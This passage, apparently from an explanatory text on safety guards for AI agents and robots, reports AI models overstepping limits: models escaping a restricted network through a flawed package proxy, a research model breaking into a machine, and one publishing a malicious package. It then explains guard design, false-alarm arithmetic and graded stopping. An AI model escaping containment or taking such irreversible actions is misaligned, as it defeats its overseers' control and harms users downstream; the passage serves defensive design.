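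A model can escape a restricted network through a connection it is allowed to use. SC Media reports that the OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face got online through a previously unknown flaw in a proxy for software packages. Blocking everything except the proxy works only if the proxy is secure. The log should therefore also cover traffic leaving each allowed service, where a connection to an unexpected address would appear.

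As a second layer, instructions should name the systems in scope, forbid the rest, and say what to do if a stated fact turns out to be false, for example: "If you find evidence that this network is connected to the internet, stop and ask." Without such a rule, the agent has to interpret a contradiction itself, and the models in the 2026 incidents mostly treated it as part of the exercise. Reminders lost much of their effect within a few turns, so the software should repeat the rule just before a risky action.

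The software can also enforce the rule without relying on the agent to stop, since the research model that stopped on its own did so only after it had broken into a machine. A reply from a public address contradicts "no internet access" even if the agent doesn't recognize this, so the guard can freeze the run and send the question to a person.

Stopping is a good fallback only while the harm can still be undone. Once Mythos 5 had published its malicious package, ending the session would not have removed the package from the registry or undone any downloads. In runtime assurance terms, publishing took the system out of the recoverable set. The guard therefore has to check actions such as publishing, sending, paying and deleting before they happen, but it can often check file reads afterwards.

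### False alarms and missed entries

Suppose the robot's fence fails in 1 of 10,000 episodes. A guard catches 99% of these failures and also stops the robot by mistake in 1% of episodes with a sound fence. In a million episodes, it catches about 99 real failures and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is real.

The guard is worthwhile only if the falls it prevents outweigh its false alarms, which depends on the policy and the penalty for a fall. In the earlier example, a delivery earns 10, a fall is penalized by 100, and the worse of the two policies falls in 90% of entries. For that policy, the guard prevents about 89 falls and so avoids about 8,900 in penalties. With 10,000 false alarms, this is a net gain only if each one loses less than about 0.9 in reward, or about a tenth of the reward for a delivery. For the policy that falls in 1% of entries, the limit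 is about 0.01. If a falling robot could kill someone, the penalty would be vastly larger than 100, and even frequent false alarms would be acceptable. When nobody has measured the conditional failure rate, assuming a high one is prudent.

A second sensor of the same quality gives the developer a choice. If the sensors fail independently, the results are:

| Rule for stopping | Real failures caught | False alarms per million episodes |
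|---|---|---|
| Either sensor triggers | 99.99% | about 20,000 |
| Both sensors trigger | 98% | about 100 |

A graded response can combine the advantages. The robot slows to 2 m/s when either sensor triggers and stops when both do. At 2 m/s it can stop within 0.4 metres, so it stays recoverable while the guard waits for confirmation, and most false alarms delay the delivery by a few seconds instead of preventing it. A software agent's guard could hold one suspicious connection for review and let the rest of the work continue.

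A supervisor who has seen a hundred false alarms is also likely to dismiss the next alarm. The guard should therefore brake or block first and alert the supervisor afterwards. Only a person who has inspected the fence should be able to restart the robot.
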